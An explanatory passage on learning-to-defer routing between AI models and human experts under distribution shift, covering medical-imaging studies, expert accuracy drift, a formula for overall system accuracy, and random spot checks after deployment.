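In *learning to defer*, software decides which cases the model handles and which go to a person, who usually decides them without advice. The ideal rule sends a case to the person when

P(person is right on this case) ≥ P(model is right on this case).

A rule trained on familiar cases estimates both probabilities from those cases, so either estimate may be wrong after a shift. In the weighting example, the model's accuracy falls from 85% to 50% while people's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, so the system should send many more cases to people. The old rule won't send them if the model remains confident.

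Wundram and Baumgartner tested two learned rules and five measures of the model's uncertainty on the retinal photographs. They measured the model's accuracy on the photographs it kept, which should improve as it passes on more of the difficult ones. With added noise, one learned rule instead passed on photographs that the model would have classified correctly. Even on familiar data, this rule mostly passed on photographs of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the model could recognise the disease. Some uncertainty measures performed better. The best was SWAG, which compares predictions from slightly different versions of the same network. No doctors took part, so the study shows which cases the rules would send to people but not whether people would classify them correctly.

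Routing rules can also change the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti and colleagues tested three rules on chest X-rays, where 3.2% of the training images were positive for a collapsed lung. When the rules sent people about a tenth of all images, that tenth included 38% to 48% of the positive ones. If the disease became more common, people would have more cases to judge and a different mix. Their galaxy experiment suggests that the mix alone can affect accuracy. Researchers should therefore measure human accuracy on the cases the rule sends, in the proportions it sends them.

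People's accuracy can also vary over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms was 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. They trained routing rules that account for such changes and compared them with a rule that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. In one test, the simulated experts followed the changing accuracy of three people who had labelled everyday photographs.

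| Person simulated | Constant-expert rule | Rule that tracks the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9 | 94.8 |

The improvement was largest for annotator 454, whose accuracy fell sharply after the 30th of 50 images. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest was not statistically clear. Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern in advance. Recent feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern, but it still added only about half a point. In these tests, the expert's performance changed but the kind of image did not. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests both kinds of change separately, first with experts whose availability and accuracy drift and then with corrupted images.

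To test a routing rule under shift, researchers should fix the rule and its threshold on familiar data, then apply it unchanged to the shifted cases. If it sends a share d to people,

system accuracy = (1 − d) × (model's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + d × (people's accuracy on the cases they receive).

Suppose the rule sends 15% of the shifted cases in the example above to people. If the AI is right on 52% of the cases it keeps and people are right on 66% of theirs, the system scores 54.1%. That beats the AI alone, at 50%, and is slightly better than sending a random 15% to people, which would score 53%. The rule would look successful if a study compared it only with the AI alone, but people would score 70% if they judged every case.

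After deployment, the system has data on people's accuracy only for the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it has no data to show when the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending some cases anyway. The hospital could pick a small share of cases at random, have the person and the model answer each one independently, and check both answers. Over time, this would also show whether people had become better than the model on a kind of case that the system otherwise never sends them.
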